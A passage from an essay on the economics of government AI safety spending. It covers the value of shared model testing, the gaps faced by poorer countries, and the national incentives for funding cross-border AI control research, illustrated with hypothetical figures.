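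In a hypothetical example, 20 governments want to know whether a new model can help attackers, and a test costs $2 million. If each runs its own test, they spend $40 million in total. If one runs it and shares the result, the other 19 have $38 million left for defences. A second test would still be worth buying, but 20 would be wasteful. If each test has a one-in-ten chance of missing a dangerous ability, two independent tests have only a one-in-a-hundred chance of both missing it.

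Concentrating AI safety research in a few countries is therefore much less harmful than concentrating mine clearance. It also has advantages, because a large institute can attract specialists whom a small one could not. The AI Office, for example, lost staff to AISI.

The argument applies only to research, and only to findings that governments share. The British security lab planned to look for foreign partners first in NATO and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries. Results that stay inside those groups do not help Kenya, whose hospitals face the same attackers. Cyber defence is also local, much like clearance. Britain's £24 million will protect its own hospitals and schools, and a country that cannot afford the equivalent gains little from knowing that an attack is possible. Testers in London or Washington may also miss failures that appear mainly in Swahili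 or Burmese.

Governments' influence over companies is also uneven. The EU can threaten a developer with a fine of 3% of its worldwide turnover, while a small country has little to threaten it with. People elsewhere benefit from European rules when a company changes a model for everyone because of them, but not when it changes only the European version.

A poorer country therefore has little reason to build a copy of AISI. It would do better with a small team that can read published findings, test models in local languages and help hospitals, banks and ministries protect themselves. Such teams are the closest thing in AI safety to the mine action programmes that Chad and Guinea-Bissau cannot fund. A donor looking for a neglected use of money could start by funding them.

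### Protecting a government's own citizens

Private funders cannot do some of this work. To judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, testers may need to know which steps have defeated real programmes, and governments keep that knowledge secret. Britain's security lab included GCHQ and the defence ministry's research laboratory among its partners for this kind of reason. Governments also run the hospitals and power grids that attackers target, or regulate the firms that do. Private donors, however, can fund critics of a government more easily than the government can. A public budget focused on cyber and biological defence may therefore be a sensible division of labour, but only if private donors cover the rest, and nobody is responsible for checking that they do.

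Governments can also argue that taxpayers' money should protect taxpayers first. The Stockholm promise covers only humanitarian aid, and governments have made no equivalent promise about AI safety. A security budget can reasonably put a country's own citizens first, as its fire service does, without being skewed.

A government that aims to protect only its own citizens will undervalue research on dangers that would cross borders. Britain has under 1% of the world's people. Suppose that £40 million of research on controlling AI would prevent 10,000 deaths worldwide, about 85 of them in Britain, and that the same money spent on hospital cyber defence would prevent 100 deaths, all in Britain. A British government with this aim will choose the hospitals, although the research would save a hundred times as many people. Every other government faces the same choice and may also leave the research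 to someone else.

If every country paid for the research in proportion to its population, Britain's share would be about £340,000. That is £4,000 for each British death prevented, compared with £400,000 through hospitals. Even a government that cared only about its own citizens should then want the research, provided that enough other countries also pay.
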